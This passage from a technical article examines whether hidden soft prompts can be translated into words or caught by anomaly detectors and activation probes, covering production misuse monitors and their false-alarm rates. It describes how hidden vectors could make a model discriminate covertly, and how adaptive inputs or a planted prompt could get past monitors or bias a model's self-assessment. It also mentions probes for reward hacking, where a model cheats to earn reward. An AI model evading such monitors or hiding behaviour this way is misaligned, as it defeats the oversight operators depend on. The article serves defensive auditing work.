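For example, one model fixed 24.90% of the software bugs in a standard test, its expert version fixed 44.05%, and the original model with a soft prompt fixed 45.65%, so R is 108%. Across 23 settings (ten in mathematics, seven in coding and six with agents that carry out multi-step tasks), R was at least 90% in 22, and the prompted model matched or beat the expert in 15. The lowest value was 88%, in a coding setting where the expert's training data were not public. The models had 7 to 35 billion parameters.

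Zhang and colleagues looked up the nearest word to every vector in soft prompts for six of these models. Each vector had started training at the embedding of a randomly sampled token, and 84–100% of the vectors still had that token as their nearest word when training ended. An auditor who projected these prompts into words would therefore mostly see the random tokens they started from.

The vectors had moved away from their starting tokens. In five of the six models, the median cosine similarity between a vector and its starting token was only 0.25 to 0.34, or an angle of 70 to 76 degrees. A likely reason the translation did not change is that most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a vector can turn far from its own word without coming closer to any other.

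Training barely changed the direction of the vectors in the sixth prompt, which was for a GPT-OSS model. The cosine between the vectors before and after training was 0.999, and they translated into nearly the same list of words. But the vectors closed only 2% of the gap in KL divergence between the model and its mathematics expert before training, and 86.8% afterwards.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a September study of vision-language models, includes an even simpler case. The researchers trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each on a small model. Two prompts made it add the numbers it received and two made it multiply them, with 86% to 100% of answers exactly right. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation, so the projection gave identical translations for addition and multiplication.

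### Can written instructions do the same?

A translation method may fail even when a good translation exists, so Zhang and colleagues studied what the GPT-OSS mathematics prompt did and tried to produce the same effect with ordinary text. They had the expert, the original model and the prompted model answer 100 mathematics questions twice each, then compared the models' next-token probabilities on the same written answers.

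The soft prompt made "But", "Check" and question marks more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. The original model tended to state a result and move on, whereas the prompted model, like the expert, stopped to question it. This behavior is easy to put into words, so the researchers replaced the soft prompt with written instructions to stop and question results.

| What the model received | Share of the gap to the expert closed |
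|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 86.8% |
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction, adding a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| Higher setting for reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The description "it makes the model check its work" is accurate, but it leaves out nearly everything that made the soft prompt effective. The instruction did little better than the neutral one.

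The masking experiment showed that this prompt acts mostly through response tokens attending to it directly. This direct attention alone preserved 80% of the prompt's improvement, and it occurs mainly in the early layers that attend to the whole text. That doesn't by itself rule out translating the prompt into words, because response tokens can attend to a written instruction in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words, but they showed only that three plausible instructions failed. They did not search systematically for a better text. This comparison also measured token probabilities, not whether the answers were correct, so an instruction that closes 2% of the gap could still raise the number of correct answers.

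The study has other limits, most of which its authors point out:

- The analysis of instructions and attention covers a single soft prompt, the one whose vectors barely turned, so it may not hold for the other five.
- For individual experts, the researchers picked the best version of each prompt using the same tests on which they report its score, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new tests.
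- Where an expert was only slightly better than the original model, R is unreliable. The highest value, 200%, comes from a gap of 2.62 percentage points.
- In one of the 22 successful settings, the prompted model also received the expert's predictions of where the bugs were.

Prompts are even harder to interpret when they are combined. In a separate test with four experts, the combined prompts raised the average score from 50.41 to 67.83, about the same as retraining the model on all four (67.79). But the prompts also affected scores outside their own fields. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the science score by 6.54 points and raised the coding score by 1.87. An auditor could not have learned this from even a perfect translation of each prompt on its own. The combination was tested on only one base model, and the only safety test covered which requests the model refuses.

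### Replacing a vector with a mixture of words

Some researchers have had more success with words by allowing several for each vector. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, treat a vector as a weighted sum of word embeddings:

p ≈ r_1·E_1 + r_2·E_2 + … + r_V·E_V

The weights r_1 to r_V are the translation, and the auditor reads the words with the largest weights. Ju and colleagues show that some mixture is always at least as close to p as the nearest single word. This guarantee is weak because the nearest word is itself a mixture, with a weight of one on that word and zero on the rest.

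The greater difficulty is that many mixtures fit equally well. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the rows are (1, 0) for "good", (0, 1) for "film" and (1, 1) for "cat". The vector (2, 2) is twice "good" plus twice "film", and also twice "cat". BERT-base, the model in the study, has 30,522 tokens and 768 numbers per vector, so generally infinitely many mixtures fit. Ju and colleagues choose among them by favouring words that, used alone as prompts, make the model respond to the task's examples much as the soft prompt does.

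They tested this on soft prompts of three vectors, trained with 100 examples per class.

| Task | Soft prompt | Mixtures of words | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.4% | 75.2% | 49.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 71.5% | 66.8% | 50.1% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 78.1% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| AGNews | 86.5% | 74.2% | 49.6% |

On the first three tasks, which have two classes, the nearest words did no better than guessing. The mixtures kept most of the accuracy. They also worked to some extent when rebuilt from the embeddings of other models, which suggests that the weights capture something about the task and not just a quirk of BERT-base.

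A mixture such as 0.87 of "something" plus 0.01 of "those" cannot be typed as text, and the model still receives a vector that matches no word. But the mixtures give an auditor a list of suggestive words, and one such list led to a discovery. The words for the SST-2 prompt included "taste" and "quality", which have little to do with films. Ju and colleagues suspected that the prompt made the model react to praise or criticism of anything. They added a sentence to each review that praised food if the review was negative and criticised food if it was positive. Accuracy fell from 78% to 52%, and from 87% to 3% for a prompt trained on the full dataset. All the sentences they tried contained words from the mixtures, so it is unclear whether those words mattered or whether any sentence with the opposite sentiment would have had the same effect.

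Two features of the method limit its use for detecting a hidden purpose. The translation can only contain the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's dataset, so it cannot include a secret trigger word that is absent from that dataset. The method also lost words that did not help with the task when Ju and colleagues translated ordinary prompts whose words they knew. "Cat" received only 1.3% of the weight in its position, and "exactly" received 0.9%, though its near-synonym "completely" received more than 20%. The method is therefore most likely to miss a supplier's undisclosed behaviour, which is likely to be irrelevant to the advertised task.

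### Distilling vectors into text

The September vision-language study went further by producing text that a person can read and type. The task was to find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs and industrial scans, after training on ten labelled images per dataset. Each soft prompt consisted of one to three vectors placed between the image and the question. The researchers had the model describe the objects in the training images while the soft prompt was active, condensed the descriptions into one instruction, and gave that instruction to the model without the soft prompt.

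The scores below measure detection accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over 20 datasets.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Text made from descriptions without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Text made from descriptions with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt | 14.7 |

On average, the text recovers little of what the soft prompt learned. It scores 12.5, matching the best method that searches for text prompts directly, but the same procedure run without the soft prompt produced text that scored 12.2. Translating the vectors therefore accounts for only 0.3 of the 3.9 points that the soft prompt added to the original model. The rest of the text's improvement comes from describing the images carefully. The 0.3 points are an average over twenty datasets. Including the soft prompt helped on ten of them, most on aerial images (by 4.1 points),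 and hurt on the other ten.

Without this control, an auditor could easily have mistaken the text for a translation of the soft prompt, even though most of it would have been the same with no soft prompt. Any claim to have translated a soft prompt needs the same comparison.

Any model can accept the text, but the vectors worked better than the text on a newer model from the same family. They averaged 11.6, compared with 9.3 for the text, and scored higher on 18 of 20 datasets.

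*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also contains the best result for nearest-word projection. The researchers replaced each trained vector with its nearest token and ran the model again. It still beat the original model on six of eight datasets, keeping about a third of the soft prompt's gain on those six, but did worse than the original on the other two. So the nearest word sometimes carries part of the effect. A reader may still learn little from that word, because the nearest tokens had stayed close to the blank space from which training started.

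### What separates the cases

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods use different information. Nearest-word projection uses only the vectors and the embedding matrix. The mixtures also use the model's responses to examples of the task, and the distilled text uses descriptions of the training images. A method with access to the task can produce good words for it even if it extracts little from the vectors. This helps explain why the words become more useful from one method to the next but less connected to the vectors.

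The soft prompts also do different things. A few suggestive words can steer a model towards "great" or "terrible", whereas a habit of checking results affects thousands of tokens in a long solution. The studies measure success differently too. Accuracy on a task with two possible answers is easy to recover, while matching an expert's probabilities at every token is far harder. A text might succeed by the first standard and fail by the second, but none of these studies applied both to the same translation.

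### Equal performance and faithful description

Even if an auditor finds a text that performs as well as the soft prompt, the text may still be a false description of it. Two prompts that each score 900 out of 1,000 on a test can lead to different answers on as many as 200 questions if their errors don't overlap.

A text can agree with a soft prompt in nearly every case and still miss an important difference. In the résumé example, suppose the minority group makes up 1% of applicants, and the text "rank by qualifications" produces the same decisions as the soft prompt for everyone else. The two agree on at least 99% of cases, even though the text omits the discrimination. A random sample of 50 résumés would contain nobody from the group about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), and in those samples an auditor would find no disagreement.

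A true description can also perform badly and be wrongly rejected. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate soft prompts into text, and the translations kept about 32% of the original performance. The correct written descriptions of the tasks did not do much better. They stated only what the tasks were, while the soft prompts also contained learned information about how to do them. Fluency is no better than performance as a guide to whether a description is true. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a model asked to put a soft prompt into words often gives a generic line about being a helpful assistant.

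A faithful description should predict what the soft prompt does on inputs that weren't used to write the description. To check this, the auditor can run the model on new inputs, once with the soft prompt and once with the description in its place, and look for differences in the outputs, especially on inputs about people or topics that a hidden behaviour might target. Each difference shows something the description leaves out. If the auditor finds none, the description may still omit behaviour that the tested inputs didn't trigger.

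However, an operator may not need a faithful description of the vectors. If a text performs well enough, the operator can deploy it and discard the vectors. In the object-detection study, this would have lowered accuracy by 2.2 points but given the operator an instruction that people can read and a filter can check.

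## Looking for unusual embeddings and activations

A soft prompt's vectors may differ measurably from those of normal text, even if nobody can translate the prompt into words. An operator can look for these differences while the model runs, using activations the model already computes.

An anomaly detector flags vectors that lie far from those of normal text. The operator builds it from a large sample of ordinary requests and needs no example of a soft prompt. An alarm suggests that the input contains something other than normal text, but it does not show what the vectors do. A rare language or a strange file format can also set it off.

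A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a specific behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack, from the model's activations. Training one requires labelled examples with and without the behaviour. An alarm is evidence that the behaviour is occurring, whether or not a soft prompt caused it. A probe for cyberattacks wouldn't react to a soft prompt that makes the model rank résumés unfairly. Neither a probe nor a monitor for unusual embeddings and activations can establish which soft prompt is in use.

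The exact-row test is more reliable than an anomaly detector where it works, because it needs no threshold. An anomaly detector is more useful for images, disguised text and cache prefixes, where the exact-row test fails.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the straight-line distance from the average is a poor measure of how unusual a vector is. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. From N vectors of normal text, x_1 to x_N, the operator calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix C, which records how much each entry varies and which entries rise and fall together:

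μ = (1/N) Σ x_i

C = (1/N) Σ (x_i − μ)(x_i − μ)ᵀ

The distance of a new vector x is then

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose each vector has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. C has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second distance is larger because 1 and −1 rarely occur together, though each is ordinary on its own.

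In GPT-OSS-20B, whose vectors have 2,880 numbers, d² averages exactly 2,880 over the sample used to compute μ and C, so a normal vector typically has a distance of about 54, not near zero. The operator therefore sets the threshold using normal text outside that sample, for example at the distance that only 1% of that text's vectors exceed. The original sample must contain more than 2,880 vectors, because otherwise C has no inverse.

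The distance treats normal text as a single rounded cloud, which is often wrong. Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, plotted the activations of a small Llama model and found a sharply peaked distribution that does not fit a rounded cloud well. Arithmetic problems also formed a separate cluster from general web text. A detector fitted only to web text might flag ordinary arithmetic. If the operator adds arithmetic to the sample, the average may fall in the gap between the clusters, and a vector unlike either would look normal.

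### Where training leaves the vectors

An anomaly detector can only work if soft prompts end up somewhere unusual. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023), Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues reported that soft prompts occupied regions of the embedding space apart from those of natural language. They warned that comparing soft prompts with words may mislead, and that because nobody can interpret the vectors, someone could use them to manipulate a deployed model. They did not derive a detection method from the finding.

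In a December 2024 study, Sedov and colleagues trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B on question answering and arithmetic, varying where the vectors started. Some started in a narrow region around zero. Others came from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the model's token embeddings, or from that distribution with its densest part left out.

The starting point and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, strongly affected where the vectors ended up. Vectors that started in one narrow region stayed there, and some that started far from the vectors of ordinary text remained far away. Sedov and colleagues found that final quality was about the same in every case, although training took longer in the distant regions. When they added trainable vectors to the last three layers, some of these also settled away from all normal activations without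 loss of quality.

The evidence on location comes from two-dimensional plots of vectors with many more dimensions, so points that look close together may be far apart. The study doesn't report distances that an operator could turn into a threshold, but it shows that a soft prompt's position depends on how it was trained as well as on its task. A soft prompt therefore doesn't have to lie in a separate region like those Bailey and colleagues described.

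The soft prompts that reproduced reinforcement-learning experts vary in the same way. Most ended up pointing in very different directions from their starting words, but the GPT-OSS prompt worked well with almost no change in direction. A detector based on the direction of the input vectors would probably classify that prompt as ordinary words, while the exact-row test would still flag it.

### Soft prompts trained inside a sentence

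The most direct evidence on activations comes from *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, an April 2026 blog post. It describes experiments with four-vector soft prompts on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

To know in advance what each soft prompt should mean, the experimenters gave one copy of the model a written instruction, such as "Be concise.", and trained the soft prompt to make a second copy predict the same next tokens without that instruction. In the ordinary version of this training, the vectors came before the user's message. In the version the post calls contextualized, they filled a gap in a short sentence such as "Be ___." or "You should ___.". The sentence changed from one training step to the next so that the vectors would not depend on a single wording.

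The ordinary prompt for conciseness closed 97% of the gap in KL divergence, and the framed one closed 99%. The vectors of the ordinary prompt were nearly perpendicular to the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. The nearest words were "London" and some unrelated words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of around 0.09, or an angle of about 85 degrees.

The experimenters then used sparse autoencoders to measure how unusual the activations were. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation x into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the few that are active. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as brevity or Spanish. Because the network was trained on activations from ordinary text, a large difference between x and x̂, called the reconstruction error, suggests that x is unlike those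 activations. This error can serve as an anomaly score, and unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that ordinary activations form a single cloud.

They measured the error at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 and compared it with the error for random tokens. At layer 17, in the middle of the network, the error was about 50 times this baseline for the ordinary conciseness prompt but close to the baseline for the framed one. The ordinary prompt for answering in Spanish was much less unusual, though it too differed most from its framed version at layer 17. An ordinary prompt may therefore stand out far less than the factor of 50 suggests.

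A third target had no written instruction. The experimenters steered the model towards dramatic literary prose by adding a fixed vector to its activations, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. Framing reduced the error at layer 17 from 0.209 to 0.053 but made the imitation worse, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76% for the ordinary prompt. Text generated with the ordinary prompt contained odd repetitions ("a scrim of grey, a scrim of wet"), which the post links to activations outside the normal range.

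The table shows how many of the features that the original instruction or steering vector activated at layer 17 were also active with each soft prompt.

| Target | Features active for the original | Shared by the ordinary prompt | Shared by the framed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Answer in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary prose | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

In the conciseness case, most of the five features that the ordinary prompt shared respond to anomalies and noise. The framed prompt also activated features for summaries and brevity. An operator could monitor the noise features for signs that a soft prompt is present, and the summary and brevity features for hints of its effect. But the framed prompt shared only about 7% of the features for "Be concise.", so a list of active features is a very incomplete description of a prompt.

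Framing also helped the model describe the prompts. When asked what the ordinary conciseness prompt meant, the model gave answers that included "Rewrite." and a garbled reference to summarising. For the framed prompt, one answer was "Be concise." The ordinary Spanish prompt made the model give its explanation in Spanish, while the framed one produced "Please respond in Spanish." For the literary prompt, the model suggested imitating the novelist J. G. Ballard, but it also named characters who do not exist.

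Training inside a sentence made the prompts easier to interpret, but it also removed most of the unusual signs an anomaly detector relies on. A deployer that requires suppliers to use this training gets prompts that are easier to check, and it doesn't need a detector to find prompts it installed itself. When a deployer is looking for hidden prompts, though, normal-looking activations are weak evidence that none is present, and they don't show that a prompt is harmless. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that this training also worked for a prompt that makes the model give wrong answers.

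The experiments were small, with one model of 4 billion parameters, very short prompts and a handful of simple targets. The post reports no error bars. Its baseline of random tokens is also a questionable standard for normal text, since users don't write random tokens. To set a threshold, an operator would need the range of errors across real requests, including code, tables and rare languages, which the post doesn't report.

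### Which positions the detector can examine

The 50-fold error applies to the soft prompt's own activations, so a detector could measure it only at the positions the vectors occupy. A cache prefix has no such positions, so a detector could measure only its effect on the positions of the text that follows.

That influence may be small. In the earlier attention-head example, the same prompt vector moved the output by a distance of 3.54 at one position but only 1.41 at another, where it received less attention. A detector at the text positions has to distinguish such shifts from ordinary differences between requests. A system prompt also shifts these activations, so the operator should collect the normal sample using the service's real system prompt.

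A replay check avoids much of this difficulty because it compares each request with the same request run on a trusted copy of the model, rather than with text in general. But it requires running the model a second time. Computing the Mahalanobis distance for one vector in GPT-OSS-20B takes about 8.3 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model.

### Probes in production

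Companies already use probes on a large scale, though to find misuse, not soft prompts. The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(w·h + b) )

If h = (1.2, −0.4), w = (2, −1) and b = −1.5, the total is 1.3 and the score is 0.79. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed h. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Checking the text with a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion operations per token.

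A probe scores each token, and the operator has to turn these scores into a decision about the whole request. Averaging all the scores hides short harmful passages. Suppose a passage of 10 harmful tokens has a raw score of 5 per token, and the other 990 tokens have −1 each. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Averaging over windows of 10 tokens and taking the highest result gives 5, which raises the alarm. However, a longer text contains more windows, any of which could cause a false alarm.

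In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured this trade-off. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts containing very large amounts of code. All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts.

| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
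|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Probe, weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe, highest average over short windows | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Probe, highest single tokens (20 heads) | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash given the text | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with short windows for further experiments. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. The researchers caution that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt their inputs to the monitor. Google has nevertheless put probes based on this work into Gemini, because they take little compute to run and a language model can take over the uncertain cases.

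Anthropic combines the two in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores. In a trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system ultimately flagged 0.05%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) likewise lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by model-based reviewers, automated investigations and people.

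Alfano, Stein and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, published by the company Reflection AI in November 2026. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and monitors a model with 501 billion. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each token's score also depends on earlier tokens. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from recorded sessions of AI agents carrying out tasks.

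They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, it then detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general language model given the text, detected 72.7% of the harmful passages. At the same threshold, the probe falsely flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Among single requests outside a longer session, it detected 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. An operator therefore can't rely on a published false-positive rate without measuring the rate on its own traffic.

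Alfano and colleagues integrated the probe into vLLM and another serving program, SGLang. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced SGLang's throughput by 0.6% when it ran on its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. An operator that already collects activations for such a probe could run an anomaly detector on them with little extra work.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect another behaviour, in which a model cheats to earn a reward without doing the task properly. Each new behaviour still needs its own examples, and developers can't collect these for purposes they haven't thought of.

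Anthropic also has a monitor that needs no probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each response for Claude to judge whether the conversation was safe. With this method, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The method takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the key-value cache. But if that cache also contains a hidden soft prompt, the soft prompt would still be active during the self-assessment and could affect the verdict.

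### When hidden prompts are rare

A low false-positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of alarms. Suppose a service handles a million requests, ten of which contain hidden vectors. A detector catches 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 9 or 10 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F )

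where π is the share of requests with hidden vectors, R is the recall (the share of those requests that the detector catches) and F is the false-positive rate. Here the result is about one in 1,050. At five minutes per alarm, people would spend more than 800 hours finding the genuine ones. For half of the alarms to be genuine, F would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

A second check on the flagged requests leaves fewer to review. If a replay also catches 95% of genuine cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent of the detector's, about 9 genuine cases and 100 false alarms remain. But the errors are rarely fully independent, since both checks might wrongly flag the same odd but harmless request.

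Detection is much easier if an intruder has attached the soft prompt to every request to one server. The detector would flag 1% of requests on a clean server and 95% on the affected one, so ten requests from each would usually be enough to tell them apart. Operators should therefore compare alarm rates between servers, customers and software versions as well as reviewing single requests.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts steps or whole tasks. If an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, and a monitor wrongly flags each step with an independent probability of 1%, then 39% of harmless tasks will raise at least one alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes this argument about published results, which are often based on scoring steps separately, although an operator has to decide about whole tasks.

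In the same paper, one activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. For example, if every positive case scored just below the top 5% of negatives, the AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold giving 5% false alarms would detect none of them. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% in the test. The paper treats the result as inconclusive because there were fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 set in advance.

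On a second set of tests, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. That is too few to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below even 10%, because a detector with a 10% rate has a 9% chance of flagging none of the 23. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

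### Testing the monitors on soft prompts

There seems to be no published test of an anomaly detector or probe on soft prompts, although one may exist. The production results all concern harmful text, and the blog post measured how unusual a few prompts were without testing an alarm. The 95% recall in the example above is therefore hypothetical.

A detector could be tested on the 20-vector soft prompts that Kongsomjit and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on thousands of tasks and released. A tester could attach these to some requests but not others and measure how well the detector separates the two groups. The test should also include soft prompts from other training methods, because starting points and learning rates affect where the vectors end up, and a detector that recognises soft prompts trained in one way may miss others.

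The tester should also score how well a detector responds to a soft prompt's presence separately from how well it responds to the prompt's effect on the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) does this for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document for the model to process. It tests detectors on 2,000 injections per model. For a Qwen model, 800 changed the model's behaviour as the attacker intended and 1,200 did not. Each detector gets one AUROC for the successful injections and another for the failed ones, both measured against the same harmless inputs. A detector with equally high scores on both responds to presence, while one that scores high only on the successful injections responds to effect. For soft prompts, the tester could replace the failed injections with vectors that leave the model's answers unchanged.

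Malicious soft prompts will be harder to obtain than harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this kind of shortage in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using spam and honesty detection. They found that with very few positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of both.

Operators that already use probes to detect misuse should check whether the probes still work when a soft prompt is attached. Probes are usually trained on ordinary text, and Kramár and colleagues found that they can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of input. A soft prompt changes the model's activations, so it could raise or lower a probe's score even when the model's answer stays the same. Operators can run the same harmful and harmless requests with and without an approved soft prompt to see how far the scores move and whether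 they need to reset the threshold or retrain the probe.

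## Getting the model to describe the vectors

People can't read a soft prompt, but a language model can process it, so an auditor can try asking the model what the vectors mean. The model can answer with a full sentence about the whole prompt, whereas nearest-word projection gives only one word per vector, often an irrelevant one.

### InSPEcT

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, developed a method called InSPEcT. It builds on Patchscopes, a framework from 2024 for copying activations from one run of a model into another run, which then turns them into text. InSPEcT has four steps:

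1. Run the model on the soft prompt's n vectors and save the activations at those positions in one layer, the source layer.
2. Write a second input that lists descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End the list with n copies of the letter x as placeholders.
3. Run the model on this second input. At a chosen target layer, replace the activations of the placeholders with the saved ones.
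4. Let the model continue the text. If it processes the copied activations as one more task description, it should write that description out.

For a 14-vector prompt trained to classify film reviews, Llama 2 7B wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

Ramati and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each classification task they trained 12 soft prompts, three at each length of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies during training so they could examine half-trained prompts too. They had the model describe every prompt three times, each time with different example tasks in the second input, and averaged the scores.

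Ramati and colleagues scored the descriptions with two measures. The class rate is the share of the task's class names that appear in the description, so a description of the film-review task that mentions "positive" but not "negative" scores 0.5. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the description shares with a correct reference text. They removed common words such as "the", compared each description with 8 to 10 reference texts and kept the highest score. Four graduate students also rated 218 descriptions, and their ratings correlated moderately with the ROUGE-1 scores (rank correlation 0.66).

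The best descriptions named every class and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompts became more accurate at their tasks, and longer prompts gave better descriptions than shorter ones. A finished prompt, the kind an auditor is likely to receive, should therefore be easier to describe than a partly trained one.

The example tasks in the second input could have supplied some of the wording, so Ramati and colleagues also tried the method without them. For a news prompt, the model then produced a long list that included the four correct classes, "World", "Business", "Technology" and "Sports", but also "Fashion", "Travel" and "Gaming". The class rate doesn't penalise the extra topics, so it can make a loose list look like an accurate description.

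The descriptions also worked unevenly as hard prompts. With one soft prompt, the model classified 95% of news articles correctly, but with that prompt's description, a list of five topics, it classified only 8.4% correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Accuracy fell from 90% to 75% for film reviews and from 96% to 62% for telling facts from opinions. Ramati and colleagues do not intend the descriptions to replace the soft prompts, and they point out that a correct description does not necessarily make the model answer with the exact class names.

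### Choosing the layers

The quality of the description depends heavily on the source and target layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are 1,024 possible pairs, and Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most of them produced nonsense. They searched for the best pair by comparing the outputs with correct descriptions of known tasks. An auditor with an unknown prompt has no correct description, so they have to use a pair that worked on other prompts.

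A layer pair chosen on some tasks may not work on others. Kongsomjit and colleagues built thousands of small classification tasks with closely related classes, such as drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar. They chose a layer pair on some of these tasks and tried it on others, where InSPEcT's output included none of the correct classes. For the instrument prompt, it described the task as deciding whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text, which is one of the example tasks in Ramati and colleagues' second input. The good results on film reviews and news may therefore depend partly on how familiar those tasks are to the model.

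### Looking for bias in a soft prompt

Auditors are usually more interested in side effects than in the advertised task. Ramati and colleagues tested for side effects with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Certain words in SNLI are known to occur so often with one answer that a model can learn to guess from the word without comparing the sentences.

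The researchers trained ten 14-vector prompts on SNLI and saved each one at eight points in training. This time they used the second input to ask the model which features are used to assign each label in the task. Words from a published list of SNLI's misleading words appeared more often in the descriptions early in training, while other common words became rarer.

To see whether the descriptions matched the model's behaviour, the researchers measured its bias towards the answer associated with each word. If "follows" is correct for 65% of the examples that contain "outside", but the model chooses it for 70%, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was usually positive for misleading words that appeared in the description and centred on zero for those that did not. A statistical test gave a probability of about 3 in 100 billion that chance alone would produce such a difference. That figure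 probably overstates the evidence, because the many combinations of word and saved prompt in the test all came from the same ten training runs.

This is the most useful result for an audit, since the descriptions revealed something about the prompts that nobody would volunteer. But the researchers relied on knowing which words to look for, and an auditor may not know them. The study covers only classification, and some outputs were too unclear to use, especially early in training. It also did not test cause and effect. To do so, Ramati and colleagues suggest editing a description, converting it back into vectors and checking whether the model's performance changes accordingly.

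### Asking about a new word

A simpler method is to put the vectors into an ordinary question. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 4B new words by training a single embedding for each and freezing the rest of the model. Each word is in effect a one-vector soft prompt that works inside a sentence, such as "Give me a ___ answer." They trained one word for each of seven behaviours, with 2,100 examples per word.

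They then asked the model for synonyms of each new word and had it answer twelve questions, such as what kind of responses the word describes. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one written instruction. To check a description, they used it in place of the new word and measured how much of the behaviour returned, a test they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

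| Trained behaviour | New word | Instruction from the questionnaire | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
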